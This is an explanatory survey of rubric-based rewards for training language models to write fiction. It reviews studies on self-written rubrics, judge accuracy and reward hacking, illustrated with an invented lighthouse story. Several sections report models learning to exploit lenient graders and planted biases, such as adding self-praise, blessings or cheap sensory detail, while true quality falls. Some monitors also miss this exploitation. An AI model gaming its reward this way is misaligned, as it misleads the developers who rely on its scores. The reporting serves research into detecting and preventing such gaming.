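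*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a way to make fewer comparisons, taken from Writing-Zero, an earlier method for tasks without checkable answers. Writing-Zero picks one draft at random from the group and compares every other draft only with that one, so 16 drafts need 15 comparisons. But if the random draft is the best story, a plain win-or-lose verdict gives all the others the same result, and the reward can't distinguish the second-best draft from the rest.

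A judge can also rank the whole group at once. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* says this is more efficient than pairwise comparison, but that the scores may depend on which drafts are in the group and how they are presented to the judge. With stories of 1,000 words each, a judge ranking a group of 16 would have to tell apart 16 similar stories totaling 16,000 words.

### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

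Moonshot AI used this kind of reward to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in 2025. For tasks that depend on subjective preference, such as creative writing, the model produces several answers, then acts as its own critic by comparing them in pairs and ranking them. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the criteria the critic uses.

Three "core" rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency and engagement, and an objective tone without flattery. Two "prescriptive" rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or their question, and the other targets sentences that explain why the answer is good. People on Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The critic must apply the criteria that Moonshot makes mandatory, but it can weigh the other rubrics against its own judgment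 of quality. It doesn't add up points with fixed weights.

So the model judges itself, but it doesn't write criteria for each prompt. The core rubrics don't cover the letter or the keeper in the lighthouse story. The clarity rubric even requires removing unnecessary detail, which is good advice for an email but risky for a story like this one.

Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with the model's answers to tasks with checkable results, such as maths and coding. The idea is that as the critic gets better at recognising correct answers, it will also get better at judging subjective ones. *Kimi K2* doesn't test this link separately, and it is far from obvious that training on maths and code would help a critic judge fiction.

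For creative writing and complex reasoning, Moonshot also starts training at a high sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random and keeps drafts different from one another. It lowers the temperature later.

Kimi K2 won 85% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that uses language models as judges. This result reflects all of the model's data and training, so it doesn't show how much the self-critique reward contributed.

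Moonshot says that, as a side effect, its rubrics may favour confident, assertive answers even where a question is ambiguous, because they penalise hedging and reward a single clear answer. Its examples are recommendations and explanations rather than fiction, but a critic with this bias might well score the story that names the sender higher than the one that leaves the keeper unsure.

### Why errors among the best texts matter most

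Every reward described so far will misjudge some texts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that misjudging the best texts does far more harm than misjudging the worst.

The argument starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, each text's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(R/β), where R is the text's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Because this multiplier is exponential, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. With β at 0.1, the multiplier for a text with a reward of 1.0 is about 148 times the multiplier for a text with a reward of 0.5. If the starting model's texts had rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top tenth would make up 63% of the trained model's output and the bottom half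 less than 1%.

A reward that ranks the worst 40% of texts in reverse order does little damage, because the model soon stops writing them. If the reward reverses the best 40% instead, the text it scores highest is better than only 60% of what the starting model wrote, and stronger training brings the model closer to writing texts like that one. The problem may not show early in training, while the model is still moving away from its worst texts. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly can still come close to the best possible result if training goes far enough.

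The proof assumes that rewards are spread as evenly as true quality, but a short yes-or-no rubric gives many good texts the same top score. A tie is less harmful than scoring the worse text higher, because training favours neither text. But the model stops improving once good and excellent stories get the same score.

Their experiments suggest that this happens often. They used GPT-4.1 to write rubrics from the prompt alone and checked how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference between two answers. Agreement was 66.2% for answers from a weaker model but only 40.3% for answers from a stronger one. The second figure is below half partly because they counted ties as errors.

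One method improved the rubrics by collecting answers from strong models, scoring them and asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished the top two. The difference became a new criterion, and the process was repeated. In one medical case, two very good answers tied until the rubric required them to say that the patient needed urgent imaging.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of rubrics. The figures are win rates against a stronger version of the same model:

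| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| After comparing one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| After comparing one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| After comparing four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

"Good" means that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the answers, and "great" means that Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Training the model to imitate strong answers gave 35.9% on general prompts and 25.8% on health, both better than the results with a rubric written from the prompt alone. In longer runs on health and finance, the models trained with simpler rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the model trained with the most refined rubrics kept its gains for much longer.

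GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues chose this to remove disagreement between the rubric author and the final judge, but it means the win rates measure GPT-4.1's preferences rather than people's. Scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians.

None of the prompts were chosen to test fiction, but the argument applies directly to stories. The lighthouse rubric separates story A from story D, but a writer needs to learn that difference only once. It gives a competent story and an excellent one the same score if both meet all four criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) treats the true quality of a text as a function of hidden criteria and argues that a rubric should capture all of them. If two stories both score 1.0, any difference in quality must come from criteria the rubric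 lacks. One might be whether the reader can trace the keeper's change of mind to the wording of the letter.

A rubric author would be more likely to think of that criterion after reading two very good stories than after reading only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues got their strong answers from better models. A model writing its own rubric would have to compare its own best drafts instead. If it preferred the wrong one, the new criterion would cause errors among the highest-scoring stories, where they do the most damage.

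## Whether a model judges better with its own criteria

A model can compare two lighthouse stories without any criteria by reading both and picking one. Writing a rubric first takes extra computation, which is worthwhile only if the model then picks the better story more often. Several groups have tested whether it does, using pairs of answers to general requests, and their results conflict.

### Why it might not help at all

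There is a simple argument that a rubric can't add anything if the model writes it from the prompt alone and then grades with it:

1. The rubric author hasn't seen the drafts, so nothing in the rubric depends on them.
2. The grader is the same model. It has the prompt too, and whatever the rubric author knows about good stories is also in the grader's weights.
3. Sampling makes the rubric a little different each time, but these random differences have no connection with which draft is better.

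So the rubric contains no evidence that the grader lacked. In terms of probability, for drafts A and B:

P(A is better | prompt, A, B, rubric) = P(A is better | prompt, A, B)

A judge that drew every possible inference from the prompt and the drafts would give the same verdict with or without the rubric.

The argument doesn't apply to every system. The rubric writers in *DR Tulu* and in Kwan and colleagues' method read outside text, so their rubrics can include facts the grader doesn't have. A rubric from a person or a stronger model can reflect a better understanding of what readers want. Showing the drafts to the rubric writer adds less information, because the grader reads them anyway.

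Writing criteria first could still help, because language models are far from perfect judges. Multiplying 17 by 23 is easier after writing down the partial products, 340 and 51, even though they add no information to the question. Similarly, "Does the letter change a decision?" is easier to answer than "Which story is better?" A list of criteria also holds every draft to one standard, whereas a model judging without one might reward restraint in one draft and lush description in the next. The list can also direct the model to something it tends to neglect, such as whether the story makes any use of the mistaken delivery.

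Each of these effects can also do harm. A grader applying four criteria may overlook everything else, including the ambiguity that makes the apology draft good. Because a self-written rubric can't add to what the model already knows, the argument limits how much the rubric can help, but not how much it can hurt.

If criteria help by organising what the model knows, a judge that already reasons before its verdict should gain less from them than one that answers immediately. Writing many rubrics for the same prompt should help a little, by averaging out random flaws in individual rubrics, and then stop helping. A rubric from someone who knows more about what people want should help much more. A rubric written for a different prompt would be a useful control. If it helped just as much, the benefit would come from making the judge reason for longer, not from the criteria.

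### Pairs where polish misleads

The largest gains come from *RubricBench*, a test of 1,147 difficult pairs of answers that Zhang and colleagues selected from existing preference data. In many pairs, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, better formatted or more confident in tone. In others, the instructions are complicated or a plausible conclusion hides faulty reasoning. Each judge chose between the two answers under three conditions: immediately, after writing its own rubric, and with a human rubric.

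When the models judged with their own rubrics, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 46.7%, and DeepSeek-v3.2's rose from 38.8% to 57.8%. Five other judges, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, gained between 1.6 and 4.4 points. With this many pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored lower even with its own rubrics, because the pairs were selected in a way that makes a judge who prefers polished responses choose wrongly more often. A judge with that bias can improve just by choosing more randomly, so DeepSeek could have risen from 38.8% to 50% without good criteria, but it would have needed them to gain the next eight points. Most of DeepSeek's improvement was in chat, where accuracy rose from 26.5% to 61.3%, and in instruction following, where it rose from 32.3% to 62.9%.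 It didn't improve on science questions and got slightly worse on safety.

Human rubrics raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 73.4% and that of the other six judges to between 82.5% and 85.3%. The annotators hadn't seen the two answers either, so it's possible to write a good rubric without seeing them. Even with just two human criteria picked at random from the list, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

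Extra computation didn't make up the difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics over several rounds didn't help either. This fits the sceptical argument if the models lack the relevant knowledge, but they may have it and fail to use it when they write criteria.

One of Zhang and colleagues' cases looks like an example of the second problem. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3% to one that asked. A model that can do the calculation presumably knows that it needs an interest rate, but its rubric didn't require the answer to ask for one.

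Such mistakes are common in the models' lists. Across five ways of generating rubrics, 54% to 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and the lists covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. The method with the highest coverage starts from general criteria chosen by people. In a separate analysis, 17.9% of the models' criteria were rated least necessary to the request, compared with 10.1% of the human ones.

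The judges also made errors when they had good criteria, which is partly why their accuracy reached only about 85%. In one coding case, the human rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

### Judges that got worse

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found much less benefit. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to reason about a pair of answers before choosing one, then gave them rubrics from the untrained versions of the same models. In their setup, the rubric writer reads the prompt and both answers. On pairs where the worse answer had the more attractive style, most rubrics hardly changed the probability the judge assigned to the right answer. For Tulu3-8B, harmful shifts clearly outnumbered helpful ones.

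Averaged over four benchmarks, self-written rubrics lowered Tulu3-8B's accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised Qwen3-8B's from 74.7% to 75.6%. Both models' scores changed by less than a point on JudgeBench, one of the four, where the better answer is the factually and logically correct one.

Rubrics differ widely in how much they help, which these averages don't show. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate five rubrics for each pair and selected 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric. Qwen3-8B scored 61.0% on these pairs without a rubric, 62.4% with a random one, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. So the judge responds to criteria, but GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. This means a "good" rubric was to some extent one that pointed to the right answer, and a model without the labels couldn't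 select rubrics this way.

Sun and colleagues found larger losses on three general benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that the criteria override a sound overall impression without replacing it with a sharper one.

| Judge | Test | No rubric | Own rubric | Change | Measured by |
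|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | RubricBench | 38.8% | 57.8% | +19.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | RubricBench | 40.2% | 46.7% | +6.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | RubricBench | 56.1% | 51.8% | −4.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | RubricBench | 52.0% | 56.4% | +4.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | RubricBench | 55.2% | 59.0% | +3.8 | Sun and colleagues |
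| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RubricBench | 56.5% | 64.4% | +7.9 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B | RubricBench | 63.7% | 57.6% | −6.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| Tulu3-8B, trained to reason | Four benchmarks | 55.0% | 52.8% | −2.2 | Kawabata and Sugawara |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason | Four benchmarks | 74.7% | 75.6% | +0.9 | Kawabata and Sugawara |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Three general benchmarks | 87.0% | 78.5% | −8.5 | Sun and colleagues |

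The two studies found opposite effects of rubrics on GPT-4o-mini, using the same 1,147 pairs. They differ mainly in the unaided judge's score, which was 40.2% in Zhang and colleagues' study and 56.1% in Sun and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues asked for a verdict with no reasoning beforehand, and a different instruction may explain the higher score in the other study. If so, a better prompt could have produced much of the gain that Zhang and colleagues got from the rubric. Self-written rubrics also did little for Kawabata and Sugawara's judges, which had already learned to reason before deciding. That result would be expected if criteria help mostly by making a judge reason.

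The effect also depends on the task. On the chat questions in *RubricBench*, GPT-OSS-120B's own rubrics raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 54.7%. On the chat questions in RewardBench, they lowered it from 96.1% to 80.7%. When an unaided judge is nearly always right, rubrics can lower its accuracy much more than they can raise it. They have more room to help a judge that is often fooled by polish.

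The effect also varies by model. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained almost eight points and Qwen3.5-397B lost six, and their unaided scores don't fully explain the difference. Sun and colleagues' five judges averaged 57.4% without rubrics and 57.3% with them. A developer who plans to train on a model's own criteria would have to test that model first, preferably on drafts like those it will grade. Drafts from a single writer tend to share a style, so polish may mislead the grader less often than it does in *RubricBench*, at least early in training.

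### Learning which criteria to ignore

Since the same model writes both helpful and harmful rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara trained a judge to tell them apart. They begin with pairs for which the preferred answer is known and calculate the judge's margin:

margin = log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer)

The margin is positive when the judge favours the right answer. The base model then writes 16 rubrics for the pair, and the margin is calculated again with each one. A rubric counts as helpful if the new margin is positive and higher than the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if the new margin is negative and lower than the margin without one.

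Suppose the unaided judge gives the right answer a probability of 40%, a margin of about −0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 70% is helpful, with a margin of 0.85. One that lowers it to 20% is misleading, with a margin of −1.39. A rubric that raises it to 45% is neither, because the judge still picks the wrong answer. Only the most helpful rubric and the most misleading rubric for each pair go into training.

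For 4,903 of 5,000 pairs (98%), Tulu3-8B wrote at least one rubric that led it to the right answer and at least one that led it to the wrong answer. Qwen3-8B did the same for 4,648 pairs (93%). The effect of a single self-written rubric on a model's judgment can thus be close to random, and the preference label is needed to tell whether the rubric helped or hurt.

Training then teaches the rubric author to prefer helpful rubrics to misleading ones. It also teaches the judge, using GRPO, to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict, with separate rewards for a correct label and a correct verdict. If the trained judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards the rubric and has the judge give a new verdict without one.

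This raised the four-benchmark average to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B, 3 to 4 points above the judges that reasoned without rubrics. The method uses about two and a half times as many tokens, but on RewardBench it still scored roughly 2 points higher than ordinary judges that used the same number of tokens to produce repeated verdicts and take a majority vote.

The trained judge withstands bad rubrics mostly because it can reject them. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained judge's fell from 76% to 70%. Removing the judge's training also reduced accuracy slightly more than removing the rubric writer's training. However, the trained Tulu3-8B judge sometimes rejected useful rubrics, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when nearly all the rubrics were good.

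The labels came from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built with AI feedback, so the trained rubrics aren't strictly self-written. The sceptical argument doesn't apply to them, because the labels are new evidence about which answers are better. To use the method for fiction, a developer would need a few thousand pairs of stories with preferences worth learning from.

### What 36,591 preferences add

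Sun and colleagues used many more labels, drawing their bank of criteria from 36,591 preference pairs in HelpSteer3. On *RubricBench*, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with criteria from the bank and 83.1% with the human rubrics. The bank thus reduced the gap to the human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3.

Part of this success may be specific to the data. *RubricBench* takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long strings of words with the test, but those pairs still come from the same labelling project as the training data, so the bank may reflect the tastes of that project's annotators. On the three general benchmarks, the judge scored 87.2% with the bank, almost the same as without any rubric.

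The labels provide weights for the criteria as well as their wording. When Sun and colleagues kept the same selection of criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. Most of the advantage over self-written rubrics therefore depends on the weights. Weights made little difference in Gunjal and colleagues' earlier experiment, where the grader could ignore them.

The same bank raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 80.3%, although the model's own rubrics had lowered it. So GPT-4o-mini can apply good criteria but doesn't write them. The bank and the human rubrics led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs while reaching almost the same accuracy. This is encouraging for fiction, where two editors might judge equally well from different lists. Sun and colleagues tested only how well models pick between answers using the bank, and did not use it to train a writing model.

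### How well models judge stories

None of these experiments has a separate category for fiction. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on stories with a benchmark called StoryRMB. For each of its 1,133 prompts, the judge has to identify the preferred story out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

GPT-4o was right 66.3% of the time, Grok-3 62.4% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 56.8%. Among small models that researchers often train as writers, Qwen3-8B scored 53.5%, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.3%, no better than guessing. Reward models trained on general preferences mostly did worse than the large language models. The best scored 49.7%, and several scored below 25%.

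The judges' accuracy varied with the quality that mattered most in each case. GPT-4o was right in 73.3% of the cases where that was fluency but only 63.4% where it was coherence. Qwen3-8B was right in 60.4% of the fluency cases and 47.0% of those where characterisation mattered most. A list of criteria could help by directing the judge to consider the characters rather than how smoothly the sentences read.

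The preferences in StoryRMB come partly from language models. Four models first scored the stories on creativity, coherence, fluency, characterisation and relevance. If their rankings agreed well enough, a majority vote decided and people checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models disagreed strongly. A judge can therefore do well partly by ranking stories as other language models do. GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok also wrote many of the candidate stories, so they sometimes judged their own work.

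About 250 of the prompts include a story by a human author, and existing judges did considerably worse when the preferred story was by a human and its rivals were by models. Experts seem to prefer human stories. Xia and colleagues cite a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) in which models' stories were three to ten times less likely to pass expert evaluation than stories by professional authors. If a model trains on its own judgement of stories, the same bias towards model stories could steer it towards typical model prose.

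Xia and colleagues assembled about 100,000 pairs of stories, some ranked by readers' engagement and others made by having a model rewrite a human story to make part of it worse, such as the ending. Training on these pairs, without any rubric, raised Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 75.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 24.3% to 61.4%. As with Sun and colleagues' bank, the improvement came with new information about which texts people prefer.

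Another collection, LitBench (Fein and colleagues, 2025), has 43,827 pairs of creative texts from Reddit with human labels, according to Xia and colleagues. Researchers could use data like this to test self-written criteria on stories directly, by having one judge compare each pair with no rubric, with its own rubric, and with an equal amount of free reasoning. Xia and colleagues asked their judges only for scores or comparisons, so their results can't show whether Llama-3.1-8B is unable to predict which stories people prefer or could predict this better if it didn't have to give a verdict immediately. None of the comparisons in the table above answers this for fiction either.

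### Which literary qualities can be put into words

Criteria can only help with qualities that a model can express in words and then recognise from the wording. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured this for 1,270 criteria in eight domains, including humour and creative writing. One model labels texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees the texts and labels but not the criterion, and writes down the rule it thinks the first model followed. The first model then applies that rule to new texts. If the labels match those from the original criterion, the written rule has conveyed what the criterion meant.

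They repeated this with 14 models of 1.2 to 73 billion parameters and looked at how the results changed with capability:

- For 321 criteria, capable models already conveyed the idea about as well as they conveyed simple, checkable rules. Many of these concern local features, such as a joke's setup and punchline or an ending.
- For 884 criteria, results were still improving with the strongest models. These more often concern the structure of a whole text, such as whether the rules of an invented world are coherent or a scene escalates.
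- For 65 criteria, results levelled off at a lower point. Many of these depend on who wrote a text and for whom, such as comic voice or a community's in-jokes. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models, did not get past the limit on any of them.

Only a small share of the creative writing criteria were in the last group, so most of the literary qualities on the list can be put into words to some extent. "The ending names the sender" should be easy to convey. "Her decision grows out of everything before it" needs a more capable model. "Only someone who had worked on a lighthouse would make this joke" might never work well. However, the list couldn't include qualities that nobody has put into words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the yes-or-no criteria in *RubricBench* may also miss gradual differences in quality, especially in creative writing.

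The wording that works best depends on the size of the model. Below about 3 billion parameters, no wording worked reliably, even for mechanical rules. At 7 billion, an explanation of the criterion most often worked best, and at 70 billion, a name, definition, explanation and examples together usually did. When Spangher and colleagues added two positive and two negative examples to the definitions of 449 criteria, the average improvement was close to zero. Quoting sample sentences to clarify a vague criterion in a lighthouse rubric may therefore help less than a clear explanation would.

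A rule's short name can be enough for one family of models while another needs the full definition. This finding favours self-written rubrics, since a model may interpret its own shorthand better than another model would. But the method tests only whether two models can pass a rule between them, and both can apply the same wrong rule.

People often agree when they judge by criteria that models convey poorly. Spangher and colleagues had a language model search earlier studies for measurements of how closely human judges agree, usually on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found figures for 37 of the 65 criteria that models convey poorly, and people agreed at least moderately on 28 of those 37. Annotators agreed at 0.72 on whom a dark joke targets, but only at 0.19 on whether a joke's premise is original.

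Of the criteria that models convey well or increasingly well, 679 had data on human agreement, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. A grader could therefore apply such a criterion consistently to thousands of drafts even though human readers would disagree about which drafts meet it.

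## How a story can meet every criterion and still be bad

A bad story can get a high score because the grader wrongly marks a criterion as met, which is a *grader error*. A story can also meet every criterion but be bad in a way that none of them covers, which is a *rubric omission*.

The criterion with the most weight in the lighthouse rubric, worth three points, is that the letter changes a decision the keeper makes. Suppose the keeper reads the letter, cries, and then does what she had already planned to do. A careless grader sees a letter and a decision and awards the points. Developers can fix this failure by using a better grader. But suppose the letter does change her decision, in a story full of clichés. Even a perfect grader has to award the points, because it must apply the rubric as written, and the rubric doesn't mention clichés.

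### Two endings for the lighthouse story

Here are two possible endings, made up for illustration. In both, as in the earlier apology draft, the letter could be from Edith, the predecessor's wife, or from Ewan. This is the explicit ending:

> Waves crashed on the rocks below, the air smelled of salt and lamp oil, and the great lamp hummed above her head. The keeper had meant to return the letter, but now she decided to answer it. Her chest tightened. She understood at last that it is never too late to say sorry. The letter was from Edith, his wife, and Edith had waited long enough.

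This is the quiet ending:

> The letter gave a box number and an initial. She had written *Not known here* on the envelope and was hunting for a stamp when the boat came round the point.
>
> She asked the boatman to wait. She had spent the winter reading the old keeper's log, and it took her two sheets to get his R right. Above it she put *I am sorry*.
>
> The boatman read the envelope. "Who's E.?"
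>
> "Mind the step," she said. "It's wet."

| Criterion (weight) | Explicit ending | Quiet ending, literal grader | Quiet ending, perceptive grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter changes a decision (3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three sensory details of the sea or the lamp (2) | Yes | No | No |
| The ending reveals the sender (2) | Yes | No | No |
| Within the length limit (1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

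Every mark for the explicit ending is correct. The quiet ending never states that the keeper changed her mind. The reader has to work that out from the abandoned envelope and the forged signature, and then notice that she dodges the boatman's question because she doesn't know the answer. A grader that looks for a sentence stating the decision gives this ending one point out of eight, and a more perceptive grader gives it four.

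Better grading helps, but the quiet ending still scores half as much as the explicit one. If these were the only two drafts in a GRPO group, the better grader would make no difference, because the explicit ending would get an advantage of +1 and the quiet one −1 with either grader.

Some readers could reasonably prefer a story that reveals who E. is. The moral in the explicit ending is harder to defend, as are the waves and salt, which would fit any story set by the sea.

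### Cheap to supply, hard to list

One sentence of the explicit ending earns both points for sensory details, and "she decided to answer it" earns three more. A writer could add either to almost any draft without changing the rest, and the rubric deducts no points for additions that keep the story within the length limit.

*Focal Reward* (2026) describes a training method that gives more weight to criteria the model often misses. In one example, a user wants help with a story about a researcher who finds a cursed artifact, and one criterion asks for suggestions on developing it further. The trained model writes the story and then appends a section called "Notes for Future Use" with five ideas. The paper presents this as an improvement, which is fair because the user had asked for help with a story in progress. But the notes meet the criterion without making the story itself any better.

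The qualities that make the quiet ending work are much harder to turn into criteria. Restraint consists of what a story leaves out, and a story with no point would also meet a criterion like "the story doesn't state its moral." Subtext depends on what came before. "Mind the step" is an evasion only because the keeper has just forged a signature. A criterion for rhythm tends to become another count, such as the number of long and short sentences.

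Surprise may be the hardest quality to write a criterion for, because the rubric author would have to describe it before the story exists. If the rubric requires a forged signature, the model will soon learn to put one in every draft, and it will no longer be surprising. If the rubric requires only a surprising ending, the grader has to decide what counts as surprising, which is close to the holistic judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

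Models already tend to supply the cheap things. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, compared published human stories with stories that five recent models wrote from the same premises, 61,608 in all. The explicit ending has three of the habits they found in the models:

| Feature | Model stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
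| Smell-based imagery | 82% | 57% |
| Emotion shown through the body | 81% | 38% |
| Emotion named outright | 8% | 29% |

The last two rows go against the standard writing advice "show, don't tell". Model-written criteria based on this rule might reward a tightening chest over the words "she was afraid", which would push models to show emotion this way even more, when they already do it much more than people do.

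A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified these features, though its judgements agreed well with people's on a sample of 240. Russell and colleagues didn't study training, so they can't say whether rubrics or any other reward caused the habits. A habit also isn't bad just because models have it. The figures do suggest that most model stories don't lack sensory detail, so few would need a criterion that asks for it.

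### When the grader is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated grader errors from rubric omissions in medicine and science. For each field, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with per-prompt rubrics in two runs, one with a weak grader and one with a strong grader. They checked the graders against a panel of three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

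The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. Most of the weak grader's errors were marking unmet criteria as met. In science, it wrongly marked a criterion as met in 19.8% of cases and as unmet in 4.4%.

Generous errors are the ones a writer can exploit. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the grader had just begun to give credit, and calculated:

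exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the grader newly credits criteria worth ten points and the panel unanimously rejects four of those points, the rate is 40%. The true rate is probably higher, because a credit stands if even one panel model accepts it.

With the weak grader, the share of newly counted progress that the panel did not consider progress climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb. HealthBench scores are consistent with this. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 0.316.

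When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with larger writer models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points each time, as it had with the smaller model.

They also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- **Half-met compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for two things and the answer has one. In a lighthouse story, the keeper might hide the letter but never lie about it, although the criterion requires both.
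- **Implied content counted as stated (34.6%).** The answer never makes the required point, and the grader fills it in from context.
- **Loose topical matches (29.4%).** The answer is about the right subject but doesn't make the required claim. A grader might accept any mention of the lamp as proof that the keeper knows her job.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Language models sorted the errors into types, so the shares are approximate.

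The medical results on implied content don't apply directly to fiction. A patient needs to be told to go to hospital, so a grader is right to reject advice that only hints at it, but a reader of the quiet ending is supposed to infer the keeper's decision. If developers made a grader stricter about implied content because that works in medicine, it would resemble the literal grader in the table and score the quiet ending lower. A good grader for stories has to accept what the text implies and reject what the grader has imagined, and the medical results don't show that GPT-OSS-120B can do that.

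### Planting a bias on purpose

Ordinary graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a failure to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they add a bias themselves. An ordinary grader scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for one irrelevant feature, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it:

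training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes the stories receives only the total. Wang and colleagues record the two parts separately, so they can tell when the total is rising only because of the bonus.

They planted four biases in both instruction following and medicine, favouring particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the rubric score stalled or fell while the total score kept rising. In the other two, the model may have produced the favoured feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

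The model began exploiting a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Blessings were slightly more common in good medical answers, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it only after 460 steps or more. Once exploitation had begun, it spread faster if the model could easily produce the feature. When asked, the model could use particular words every time, but it managed the required format only 66% of the time, and that bias spread much more slowly.

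If the same holds for fiction, the most dangerous biases are towards things that good stories contain. A grader that overrates sensory detail would be easy to exploit, because early in training the better lighthouse stories may well have more of it, and any model can add it. This is a guess based on other domains, as Wang and colleagues didn't train on stories.

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on *WritingBench*. The original model scored 4.5, and the models trained with a planted bias scored between 3.3 and 4.0. Not all of that drop comes from the biases, because medical training with no planted bias also lowered the score, to 4.1. On Arena-Hard, the scores of several models that exploited the biases fell little or not at all. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model judging that benchmark also gives higher scores for some of the same tricks.

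Exploitation is also hard to spot in a single answer, because a detail such as lamp oil is unremarkable until it appears in every story. Monitors that examined answers from one training step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. An agent that could compare early answers with late ones found it in all six, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps.

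### When the grader is right and the answer is still worse

Mahmoud and colleagues next tested whether the rubric left anything out, using the medical model trained with the strong grader. The three panel models compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

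The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

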